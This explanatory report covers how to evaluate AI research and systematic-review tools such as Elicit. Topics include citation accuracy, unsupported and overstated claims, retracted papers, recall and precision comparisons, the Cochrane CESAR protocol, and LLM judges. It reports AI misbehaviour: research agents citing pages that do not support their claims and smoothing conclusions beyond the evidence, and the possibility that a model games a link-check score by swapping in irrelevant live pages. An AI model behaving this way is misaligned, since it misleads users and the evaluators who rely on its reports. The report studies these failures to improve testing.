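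Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave the same three models a link checker, urlhealth, to use while answering 435 of the questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The improvement for GPT-5.1 may be overstated, because a separate breakdown of its links lists 1.8% as likely invented and 19.7% as impossible to classify. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the checker had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead.

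The experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model could have improved its score by replacing a dead link with a live page that didn't support the claim.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as deep research agents. Their program split each report into sentences, matched them to citations and fetched the cited pages. An LLM judge, a language model that marks another system's output, then decided whether each page was on the topic and whether it supported the sentence. Four of the models show the pattern:

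| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Among the 11 frontier models, support for the cited claims ranged from 39% to 77%. Clicking a few links and glancing at the pages would therefore give a much better impression of these reports than checking whether the pages support the claims.

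The support figures may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation wasn't meant to cover them all. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain. For the topic check, it received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the same limit applied to the support check. If it did, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence came later on the page.

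Each model may also have answered only 30 of the 130 questions the paper describes, because every model's rate of producing a valid report matches a whole number out of 30. The 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is still hard to dismiss, since the same judge evaluated both, although the matching rule would penalize a model more if it puts one citation at the end of each paragraph.

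### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page fetches, that two of the models could make. The share of supported claims fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
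| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

From the top row to the bottom, GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude lost 22, an average of 42. At every depth, the links worked and the pages were on topic.

The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and the top row may rest on very few. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. In that case, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, would run from 52% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 96% for Claude. Claude's final score of 57.9% is well inside the second interval. Still, Claude's score fell at five of the six steps, so a real decline seems likely, but the size of that decline is very uncertain.

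GPT-5.4's fall is too large to be explained by a small sample. Even without the top row, its score dropped from 45.9% to 16.7%, percentages consistent with samples of about 100 and 120 citations. Onweller and colleagues suspect the cause is that models have trouble keeping facts straight when they read many sources. Longer searches may also lead to reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it undermines the assumption that an agent that has read more pages will cite them more accurately.

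### Claims that no listed source supports

When a cited page doesn't support a claim, another page in the same list might. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) uses two grids to tell whether another listed source supports the claim or none does. Each grid has a row for each statement in the answer and a column for each source. One grid shows which sources the statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it, according to an LLM judge. If a row in the support grid is empty, the judge found no support for that statement in any listed source.

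The team put 303 questions to public search and research tools and reported the results as of August 2025. No listed source supported 12.5% of the statements relevant to the question from GPT-5's deep research mode, 53.6% from Gemini's, 74.6% from You.com's and 97.5% from Perplexity's. For four ordinary AI search engines, the share was between 23% and 47%.

These percentages may be inaccurate because the judge's decisions on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human decisions in a sample of 100. The team also left out about 15% of the web pages because it could not read them, and some of these were behind paywalls. A claim that relied on a paywalled journal article could therefore count as unsupported.

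Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile and may contain a mistake. For Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of statements are unsupported, yet 58.0% of citations are accurate, and every accurate citation should belong to a supported statement. For three of the seven systems in the deep research comparison, including GPT-5's, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although the definitions don't require this. The study is reasonable evidence that unsupported statements were common in 2025, but it is a poor basis for ranking products.

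### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

A score for the finished report doesn't tell a developer what to repair. Hirsch and colleagues, who measured error rates for the separate agents in Nvidia's AI-Q, also trace each faulty sentence in a report back to its origin. In AI-Q, searchers collect material, researchers turn it into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. The method starts with the orchestrator and compares the sentence only with what the orchestrator received:

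1. If that material doesn't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. If the support depends on passages that had no citation, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. If cited passages support the sentence but the sentence has no citation, the error is uncited output.
4. If the sentence has citations but lacks one that it needs, the error is insufficient citations.

If the sentence passes all four tests, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats them there. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

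The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 30% of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The researchers' notes had a far higher error rate than the orchestrator's sentences, but many of those notes never reach the report. The method also stops at the first error it finds when tracing back from the report. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. The researchers' share of 14.8% is therefore probably too low.

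Based on these findings, the team separately tested two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator word-for-word extracts from web pages instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information that lacked a citation. Across 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change, but this gain could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of three to four points. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Neither change noticeably lowered the quality of the reports, so both are worth testing on a larger set of questions.

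### Retracted papers

An assistant can report a paper accurately and still mislead the reader if the journal has retracted it. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes a June 2025 test in which the magazine asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. None of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only 5 of the papers. Elicit said it removed papers flagged as retracted in OpenAlex and was still gathering retraction data from other sources.

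Tools built for scientists didn't do better than general chatbots in a larger comparison. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are built for scientists, didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. The results may not apply to paid or newer versions, and the Consensus retest shows how quickly a maker can improve its tool.

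A tool can also avoid retracted papers by failing to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested tools with questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and DeepSeek only one, but ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind the question. To tell whether a tool rejects retracted papers or fails to find them, a tester should also ask about similar papers that are still valid and check whether the tool finds those.

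Training doesn't reliably give a language model information about retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that about a third of them were there. In a sample of the papers it found, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. Looking papers up is much more reliable. In another sample, OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers, although all of those retractions were at least two years old and newer ones may take time to appear. Human authors miss retractions too, and 53% of the papers in that sample had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

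An average score can hide the problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes this measure:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ citations that support claims)

A tool that cites broadly from PubMed may often score about 0.998 even if it never checks for retractions, because retracted papers are rare. The score becomes informative on topics where retractions are concentrated, so testers should choose questions from those topics. Even a perfect score would show only that the tool avoids retracted papers, and many weak studies are never retracted.

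### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

An answer can give the wrong impression even if every citation in it is accurate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues looked for one form of this in answers to 168 debate questions. They called an answer one-sided if it left out one side entirely. By that definition, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 80.1% of Gemini's and 94.8% of Microsoft Copilot's.

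But the questions were leading. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a tool that lists reasons is doing what the user asked. The measure is also crude, because an answer passes if it has a single sentence for the other side. Where nearly all the evidence agrees, giving both sides equal space would be misleading. A better test compares the strength of each conclusion with the strength of the evidence.

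*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures "smoothing" in seven recent systems. Smoothing means drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. The paper's program extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one LLM agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for exceptions and contrary results. The program groups this evidence by subject, and an LLM judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading.

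One report, for example, concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion. It cited a paper that found people preferred the newer system's pictures, but a table in the same paper showed that the newer system scored lower on an automatic test. The conclusion could still pass a check of whether the citation supports it, because the paper does contain the favorable result.

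On the largest of the four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Poor reading of sources may be part of the cause, since another system, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Gemini also cited far more documents than the GPT models, which gave the skeptical agent more places to find an exception. The number of documents probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because within each system, reports with more documents scored barely worse.

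The scores still depend on a judge's view of how much an exception matters, and an agent told to look for exceptions will often find some. The method also compares conclusions only with the documents the report cites, so if the assistant in the vitamin D example never found the three larger trials, its conclusion could get a perfect score.

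## Why do two tests of the same tool give different results?

Testers can use a finished systematic review to measure how many relevant studies a tool misses. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question and include those that meet written criteria. The tester gives the tool the same question and counts how many of the included studies it finds.

Two tests of Elicit found very different levels of recall (also called sensitivity), the share of relevant studies that a tool finds. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) found an average recall of 39.5% across four reviews. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues) found an average of 95.0% across 888 reviews.

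### How the two tests worked

Lau and Golder tested Elicit on four reviews. Two were public health reviews, on the harms of vaping and on the cost-effectiveness of programmes to increase physical activity. The other two, on fertility treatment and breast reconstruction, came from Cochrane, a non-profit network that publishes systematic reviews of health care. For each review, they wrote a question for Elicit, which returned the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant. Elicit then proposed screening criteria, they edited these to match the original review, and Elicit scored each paper against them. They counted a study as found only if it was among the 500 and passed the screening.

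Tang and colleagues used the titles of Cochrane reviews as search queries and counted how many of each review's included studies the search returned. They tested screening and data extraction separately, on smaller sets of reviews. Their November 2026 conference abstract gives no test date or product version, but Prasad, one of four Elicit employees on the team, had posted matching figures on the company's blog on 6 May.

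| | Lau and Golder | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of test | 24 February to 11 March 2025 | Not stated, probably before May 2026 |
| Version | Elicit Pro, Review mode | Not stated |
| Query | A question based on the review's criteria | The review's title |
| Result limit | 500 papers | Not stated |
| Stage measured | Search and screening together | Search alone |
| Eligible studies | 206 from four reviews, including 11 that only Elicit found | 7,532 from 888 reviews |
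| Who ran the test | Two university researchers with no declared conflicts of interest | Four employees of Pfizer and four of Elicit |

### Separating search from screening

Lau and Golder's 39.5% combines losses at two steps. They also report how many eligible studies Elicit never found and how many it found but then rejected, which is enough to separate the steps:

| Review | Eligible studies | Found by search | Kept after screening | Search recall | Final sensitivity |
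|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 58 | 27 | 16 | 46.6% | 27.6% |
| Physical activity | 51 | 24 | 13 | 47.1% | 25.5% |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 | 53.3% | 35.6% |
| Average of the four | | | | 56.0% | 39.5% |

If Elicit had made no screening mistakes, its average sensitivity would have been 56%. Screening mistakes therefore account for about 16 of the 55 percentage points between the two headline figures, and the search accounts for the other 39.

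The two teams' screening results also differ. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit kept 81 (70%) of the 115 eligible studies that its search had found. In Tang and colleagues' test of abstract screening, it kept 96.9%. If Tang and colleagues' results for search (95.0%) and abstract screening both held for the same review, Elicit would find and keep about 92% of the eligible studies (0.950 × 0.969).

### What else could explain the gap

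Some studies may have been missing from the collection that Elicit searches. Lau and Golder found 76 of the 91 studies that the search missed in Semantic Scholar, Elicit's main source of papers. Leaving out the other 15 would raise search recall only to 60%, so they concluded that Elicit's searching was a bigger problem than its access to papers. The check isn't conclusive, because Elicit was searching about 126 million papers, far fewer than Semantic Scholar holds. Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a working digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a publication, which probably excluded some reports that are hard to find.

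The number of results each test allowed could matter much more, because recall can rise but never fall as the list gets longer. If Elicit ranked a study 800th, Lau and Golder would count it as missed, but a test that allowed 1,000 results would count it as found. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from this difference without knowing what limit Tang and colleagues used.

Tang and colleagues' reviews were also smaller, with an average of 8.5 eligible studies, compared with about 50 in Lau and Golder's. A review with few studies often has a narrow question, which may be easier to search for. Small reviews also count as much as large ones when recall is averaged over reviews. Suppose a tool finds all four studies in each of nine small reviews and 32 of the 64 studies in a tenth. Its average recall is 95%, but it has found only 68 of the 100 studies. Tang and colleagues averaged recall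 this way and don't report what share of all 7,532 studies the search found.

The queries differed too. A Cochrane title such as "Vasodilators for women undergoing fertility treatment" includes a treatment and a group of patients, and the abstracts of relevant trials will probably mention both. Lau and Golder's question on physical activity was about interventions that "could be funded or provided by local authorities in the UK", which few abstracts would mention. Elicit did best on the fertility review, but it found only 53% of the studies on breast reconstruction, also a Cochrane topic, so the choice of Cochrane reviews can't explain the whole gap.

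Elicit may also have improved. Lau and Golder describe an earlier test by Bernard and colleagues, whose April 2023 search found 3 of the 17 studies in one review, or 17.6%. By the same calculation, Lau and Golder's own results ranged from 24.0% to 66.7%. These figures are consistent with steady progress, but the topics differ, and one review is very little evidence.

A tester could settle much of this by running Lau and Golder's four questions and the titles of the same four reviews through the current version, then counting the studies found in the first 500, 1,000 and 5,000 results. If 95% of the studies now appeared in the first 500 results for the old questions, the product must have improved. If reaching 95% took the titles or the longer lists, the two teams had mostly measured different things.

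Until someone runs such a test, a team that needs every relevant study shouldn't rely on Elicit's search alone. Cochrane reproduces guidance from February 2026 that lists Elicit as acceptable for exploring the literature, but not for formal evidence retrieval. In a 2026 announcement, Elicit similarly advises users to start with several keyword searches, which other people can repeat exactly, and then add its semantic search, which matches meaning, to catch what the keywords missed.

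### Studies that the human reviewers missed

A finished review is an imperfect reference standard because its searches miss studies. Elicit found 11 studies that met the original reviewers' criteria but that the reviewers had missed, including four fertility treatment trials that were in neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the two main medical databases.

Lau and Golder put the average sensitivity of the original searches at 94.5%. That figure is too high, because a study the original searches missed counts against them only if Elicit found it. A fairer estimate uses only the 81 eligible studies that Elicit kept. The original searches had found 70 of them, or 86%. Even this is probably too high, since well-known studies are easy to find by either method.

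Tang and colleagues treated the published lists as complete, so a tool gets no credit in their test for finding an eligible study that the reviewers missed. This could make a good search tool look slightly less useful than it is.

Lau and Golder also compared precision, but they measured it at different stages. They report an average of 41.8% for Elicit after it had screened its results, and 7.55% for the original reviews before people had screened theirs. Before screening, Elicit had returned 2,000 papers for the four reviews, of which 115 (5.75%) were known to be eligible. On that comparison, Elicit's search was no more precise than the traditional ones. Its screening step still saved people from reading most of the 2,000 abstracts, but it also lost 34 eligible studies.

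### How rare the relevant papers are

Tang and colleagues tested abstract screening on 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant papers from 108 reviews. Elicit's sensitivity was 96.9%, its specificity was 92.5%, and 70.1% of the papers that it kept were relevant. As in the earlier example of 1,000 papers, precision falls when relevant papers are rare. If *p* is the share of papers that are relevant before screening, then

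precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

In the test, *p* was about 15%. In many systematic reviews it is far lower. The teams behind Lau and Golder's breast reconstruction review screened 6,308 records to find 41 publications, or 0.65%. Applying the same sensitivity and specificity to different sets of papers gives:

| Set of papers | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept | Precision |
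|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' test | 931 | 5,162 | 902 | 387 | 70% |
| Vaping review | 56 | 325 | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| Invented review | 50 | 4,950 | 48 | 371 | 12% |
| Breast reconstruction review | 41 | 6,267 | 40 | 470 | 8% |

The tool can still be useful despite its low precision. In the invented review, people would have to read about 420 papers instead of 5,000 and would miss one or two of the 50 relevant ones. But a user who treated every paper the tool kept as relevant would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

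The calculation assumes that specificity stays the same, which it may not. It is easier to reject a paper on an unrelated disease than a trial with the right drug but the wrong patients. For example, Tang and colleagues found that specificity was 92.5% for abstract screening but 70.1% for full-text screening, where the irrelevant papers are usually ones that looked relevant from their abstracts.

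Elicit compares its performance on abstracts with that of pairs of human reviewers, for whom it reports a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 69%. The comparison would be fair only if the people and the tool had screened the same papers. If the people had screened more borderline cases, their lower specificity would be weak evidence that they were less skilled.

### Elicit's screening test of 2025

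In March 2025, Elicit published a smaller screening test based on 58 systematic reviews. It used a language model to pick out papers that each review had included, and counted these as relevant. For the irrelevant papers, Elicit entered the 58 review questions into Consensus, a rival search tool, and took the results. It removed any that a language model rated too relevant, because some of them might have been eligible.

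Elicit kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. The filter removed mislabelled papers but probably also some of the hardest irrelevant ones, so it may have affected the specificity. The company said that Elicit "correctly screens in 94% of papers", which a reader could easily mistake for overall accuracy. In the invented review of 5,000 papers, a tool with these rates would keep 47 relevant papers and about 1,840 irrelevant ones.

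Elicit then raised its recall figure. It attributed about half of the wrongly rejected papers to bad screening criteria that the tool had written. It reasoned that users would probably check the criteria before screening, so real-world recall would be about 96.4% "given correctly specified criteria". The higher figure assumes that users notice every bad criterion and that their corrections never cause new mistakes.

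Lau and Golder's results cast doubt on that assumption. They used the same feature at about the same time and edited the criteria by hand, yet Elicit rejected 30% of the eligible studies that its search had found. One reason may be that strict criteria are hard to confirm from an abstract. Elicit rejected one fertility trial for not explicitly reporting outcomes such as live births and miscarriage, and several physical activity studies because their UK setting was uncertain. Careful editing could therefore lower recall as well as raise it.

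The screening was also inconsistent. Elicit kept nine papers from before 2015 even though the criteria excluded them. It returned one study twice and scored the copies 4.1 and 4.8, so it rejected one and kept the other. On breast reconstruction, it rejected one study with a score of 4.8 and kept several others with the same score. A user would find such faults only by checking individual decisions.

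### What counts as a correct extraction

Results for data extraction vary even more. Elicit reports that the consultancy VDI/VDE checked the tool's output for a review of educational interventions and found 1,502 of 1,511 extractions correct (99.4%). *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, which used published reviews on glaucoma, rated only 51.4% of Elicit's 1,274 responses as accurate.

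Part of the difference comes from the scoring. In the glaucoma study, 51% of responses were fully correct, 13.7% were correct but lacked necessary detail, 22.4% were missing and 12.5% were wrong. Counting the incomplete responses as correct would raise the score for the same output from 51% to 65%, and also excluding the missing ones would raise it to 84%.

*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* compared Elicit's extractions from 20 randomised trials with those of a human reviewer, for seven details per trial. Elicit's version was equal to the human one in 20.7% of cases, contained more in 29.3%, was partially equal in 45.7% and deviated in 4.3%. A maker could advertise 96% agreement by counting every case that didn't deviate, while a critic who required the full content could report 50%.

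Test results also depend on which details the tester asks the tool to extract. In the same study, Elicit gave more information than the human reviewer about the design of every trial, but 95% of its extractions of the intervention's effects were only partially equal to the reviewer's. Tang and colleagues scored 319 extraction tasks from 28 Cochrane reviews and found 95.6% accuracy, but they tested only methods, participants and interventions, not the trial results, which a doctor needs most and which seem harder to extract.

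Most of these tests come from medicine. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues compared Elicit's output with human extractions from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences, because earlier tests of language models had covered few disciplines and types of review. A tool that does well on randomised trials may do worse on field studies, which report their methods in less standard ways.

People also make mistakes when they extract data. In six ongoing reviews, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared extraction by the language model Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. Accuracy was 91.0% with Claude and 89.0% without, and major errors affected 2.5% and 2.7% of the data, respectively. If a tester uses one person's unchecked extractions as the reference standard, some of a tool's correct answers may therefore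 be counted as errors.

Elicit also cites a randomised noninferiority trial in which its hallucination rate of 1.0% "matched experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points". In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be, then test whether the data rule out a larger difference. The result depends on that margin, which Elicit's announcement doesn't give. If the data points were divided equally between Elicit and the reviewers, and both had a rate of 1.0%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±0.55 percentage points, which would be strong evidence against a large difference in hallucinations. The interval would be wider if errors clustered within papers.

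A low hallucination rate still wouldn't show that the extractions were complete, because a tool that left every difficult cell blank would invent nothing. In the glaucoma study, missing responses were almost twice as common as wrong ones. In another test, Helms Andersen and colleagues found more hallucinations than Elicit's trial did, with seven in the combined output of Elicit and ChatGPT, or 4% of the extracted data. They proposed replacing the second human extractor with an AI tool and having a person compare its output with the first extractor's. That comparison would catch many blanks and hallucinations.

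### Tests by makers and outsiders

Makers of systematic-review tools often report better results than outside testers do, and not only for Elicit. Nested Knowledge's *NK Capabilities and Validations* (2025) lists 94% accuracy for screening and 90% for data extraction with the company's review software. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that the same software had accuracy and recall between 82% and 90% when screening abstracts. Its extraction accuracy was about 73% overall and about 66% for cost data.

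This pattern doesn't prove that makers manipulate their tests. Makers know which settings and queries suit the product, can test the newest version, and can afford large samples. An average estimated from 888 reviews is much more reliable than one estimated from four. But a maker can also try several reasonable ways to run a test and report the one with the best result, or leave a disappointing test unpublished. Readers can't tell how often this happens.

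Outside tests have their own weaknesses. Lau and Golder's paper came out more than six months after their searches, by which time Elicit had probably changed. Golder had also worked on the two public health reviews they used to judge Elicit. That might have biased decisions about borderline studies, but it can't explain why Elicit's search missed 33 of the studies in the two Cochrane reviews.

A headline number can be much larger than the sample behind each result. Prasad attributes Elicit's results for search, screening and extraction to "994 Cochrane reviews", but Tang and colleagues used 108 reviews for abstract screening, 74 for full-text screening and 28 for extraction. The full-text test covered 377 papers. Its published percentages are consistent with Elicit keeping 212 of 213 relevant papers, so the 99.5% sensitivity reflects one missed paper.

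Old reviews also create a risk of leakage, where a model has already seen the answers. Lau and Golder chose recent reviews to avoid this. Tang and colleagues used open-access Cochrane reviews, whose lists of included studies and tables of extracted data may have been in a language model's training data. If so, the model could do better on them than on a new review. Comparing results on older and newer reviews would be a simple way to check for leakage, but their abstract doesn't report this comparison.

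A tool's maker could remove much of the doubt by publishing the list of reviews, the queries, the result limit, the tool's version and the result for each review. Outsiders could then repeat the test with the same settings and find which change in the method makes the score fall.

### Testing several tools under one protocol

Cochrane has started a study that should make such comparisons fairer. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out its protocol, known as CESAR. Teams updating real Cochrane reviews will use AI tools for some of the work, and the researchers will compare the results with those of the usual method, in which two trained people complete each step independently. The study covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

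The design comes from the platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments at once. All the tools share one protocol and one comparison group, and the researchers can drop a tool that does badly or add a new one without starting again. This suits products that change every few months.

Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, describe a planned study that will cover 10 to 15 reviews and allocate the tools at random. It will measure accuracy, time and ease of use. The researchers will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the output changes, which a single run can't show. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on AI search tools, notes that Elicit's results have varied when people repeated the same search.

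Researchers haven't agreed on how good an AI tool must be, so the CESAR team based its limits partly on a survey of what people who work on reviews expect. A tool leaves the study if it fails either of two tests:

| Measure | Stop if the result is below | Stop if the top of the 95% confidence interval is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity of full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
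| Sensitivity of data extraction | 90% | 98% |

The confidence interval allows for small samples. If a tool keeps 45 of 50 relevant papers, or 90%, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the tool might still reach 95% and stays in the study. If it keeps 450 of 500, also 90%, the interval runs from about 87% to 92% and the tool is dropped. Staying in the study therefore doesn't show that a tool has reached 95%. By the same rule, Elicit's screening would have failed with Lau and Golder's result of 70% and passed with Tang and colleagues' 96.9%.

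The team will also grade errors by their consequences. A major error is one that could lead to a false conclusion if nobody corrected it, and the team will drop any tool that makes major errors in more than 3% of its extractions. It will then work out how the errors would have changed the review's combined results and the stated certainty of the evidence. *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* (Gartlehner) describes this as the first attempt to measure that effect.

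CESAR has limits too. Its reviews are a convenience sample, and the team plans only exploratory and descriptive statistics. Gartlehner also discloses that RTI International, one of the two institutions he lists, has owned a share of Nested Knowledge since 2024. Nested Knowledge and Laser AI are the two tools Cochrane selected from 48 submissions. Cochrane says the selection isn't an endorsement, and it was aiming for results in the latter part of 2026.

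Elicit reached the shortlist of nine but was not one of the two tools selected. Five more tools are on a reserve list and could join later. Even if Elicit joined, the study would not resolve the disagreement about its search, because none of the three tasks tests searching. Gartlehner encourages other teams to adapt the protocol, and one could add search as a fourth task, with the same questions and result limit for every tool.

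## Who or what should mark the answers?

To measure accuracy, a tester can ask experts to judge the answers, compare the answers with a reference standard prepared in advance, or use an LLM judge. The choice affects both the score and the cost, and an LLM judge can make more mistakes than the tool it marks.

### What marking costs

Experts are the most expensive option. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five of them an average of $31 an hour to compare reports from systems such as Elicit and OpenAI's deep research agent. Comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or about 90 when the experts also marked relevance, coverage and citations separately. Two experts made each of the 200 basic comparisons, which works out at over 300 hours and nearly $10,000. Hirsch and colleagues paid $35 an hour for citation-checking tasks that took about 10 minutes,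 or nearly $6 each.

LLM judges cost far less. For *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) made 129,770 requests to five judges in about 24 hours for $236.69, or roughly 0.2 cents per request.

A reference standard takes expert time to create, but testers can reuse it for each new version of a tool. It works best for questions with short, fixed answers, such as the number of participants in a trial. It can also contain errors. Elicit quotes researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who found that AI correctly identified all the countries in a paper, including some that a human extractor had missed.

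| Method | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | High for every answer | Experts disagree and differ in strictness |
| Reference standard | High at first, then low | Some entries are wrong or incomplete |
| LLM judge | Very low | The judge is too strict or too lenient, or favours AI-written text |

### Rubrics

Long answers have no single correct version, so testers often mark them with a rubric, a list of criteria that every marker applies to every answer. A simple rubric for the vitamin D question might be:

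| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the effect on falls correctly for people living at home | 2 |
| Cites the largest trial | 1 |
| Gives the dose used in each trial it cites | 1 |

An answer scores 3 out of 4 if it gets the effect right and cites the largest trial but leaves out the doses. A criterion such as "is well researched" would be much less useful, because each marker would have to decide what it means.

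Overlapping criteria also cause disagreement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses separate labels for whether a cited page is relevant to a claim and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a calculus textbook is cited for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums. However, the criteria for relevance also included whether the page provided supporting information. The six language models that drafted the labels disagreed on 263 of the 624 relevance decisions and 115 of the 624 support decisions.

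### Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two people, A and B, mark the same 100 citations:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 citations, but much of that agreement could be luck. If each of them passed 90% of the citations at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

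kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If A and B had each passed half of the citations and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. Comparing kappas can therefore mislead when the pass rates differ.

A tester can avoid this problem by looking at the failures separately. A and B each failed 10 citations but had only 5 of them in common, so their agreement on failures is 50%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found agreement of only 27% to 30%, by the same measure, between automatic judges that marked citations from AI research assistants. The judges mostly agreed on which citations were good, but each would have given a developer a very different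 list of bad ones.

Removing criteria that markers can't apply consistently can improve agreement. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this on several benchmarks, and on one of them the kappa between the judges' verdicts and human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743. But the shorter rubric tests less. It could leave out whether a conclusion is too strong for its evidence, which is hard to judge consistently but may matter more to a doctor than anything else in the answer.

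### Elicit's 94% accuracy figure

An LLM judge produced Elicit's 2025 figure of 94% accuracy for data extraction by comparing the tool's output with both the 128 vetted answers and the text of each paper. Elicit said it had previously found judges given both more trustworthy than judges given only one. It also said that LLM marking had agreed with manual checking 89% of the time. The two therefore disagreed on about 11% of answers, nearly twice the tool's reported 6% error rate.

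If the 89% applies to these answers and the manual checks are right, the tool's true accuracy could be between 83% and 95%. At the low end, all the judge's mistakes are wrong answers it passed, so accuracy is 94 − 11 = 83%. At the high end, the 6% it failed are all correct and another 5% of all answers are wrong but passed, so accuracy is 94 + 6 − 5 = 95%.

The sample is also small, so even with a perfect judge, 120 correct answers out of 128 would be consistent with a true accuracy between about 88% and 97%. Elicit could have reduced the uncertainty about the judge by publishing how often the judge passed wrong answers and how often it failed correct ones.

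### Correcting a judge's score

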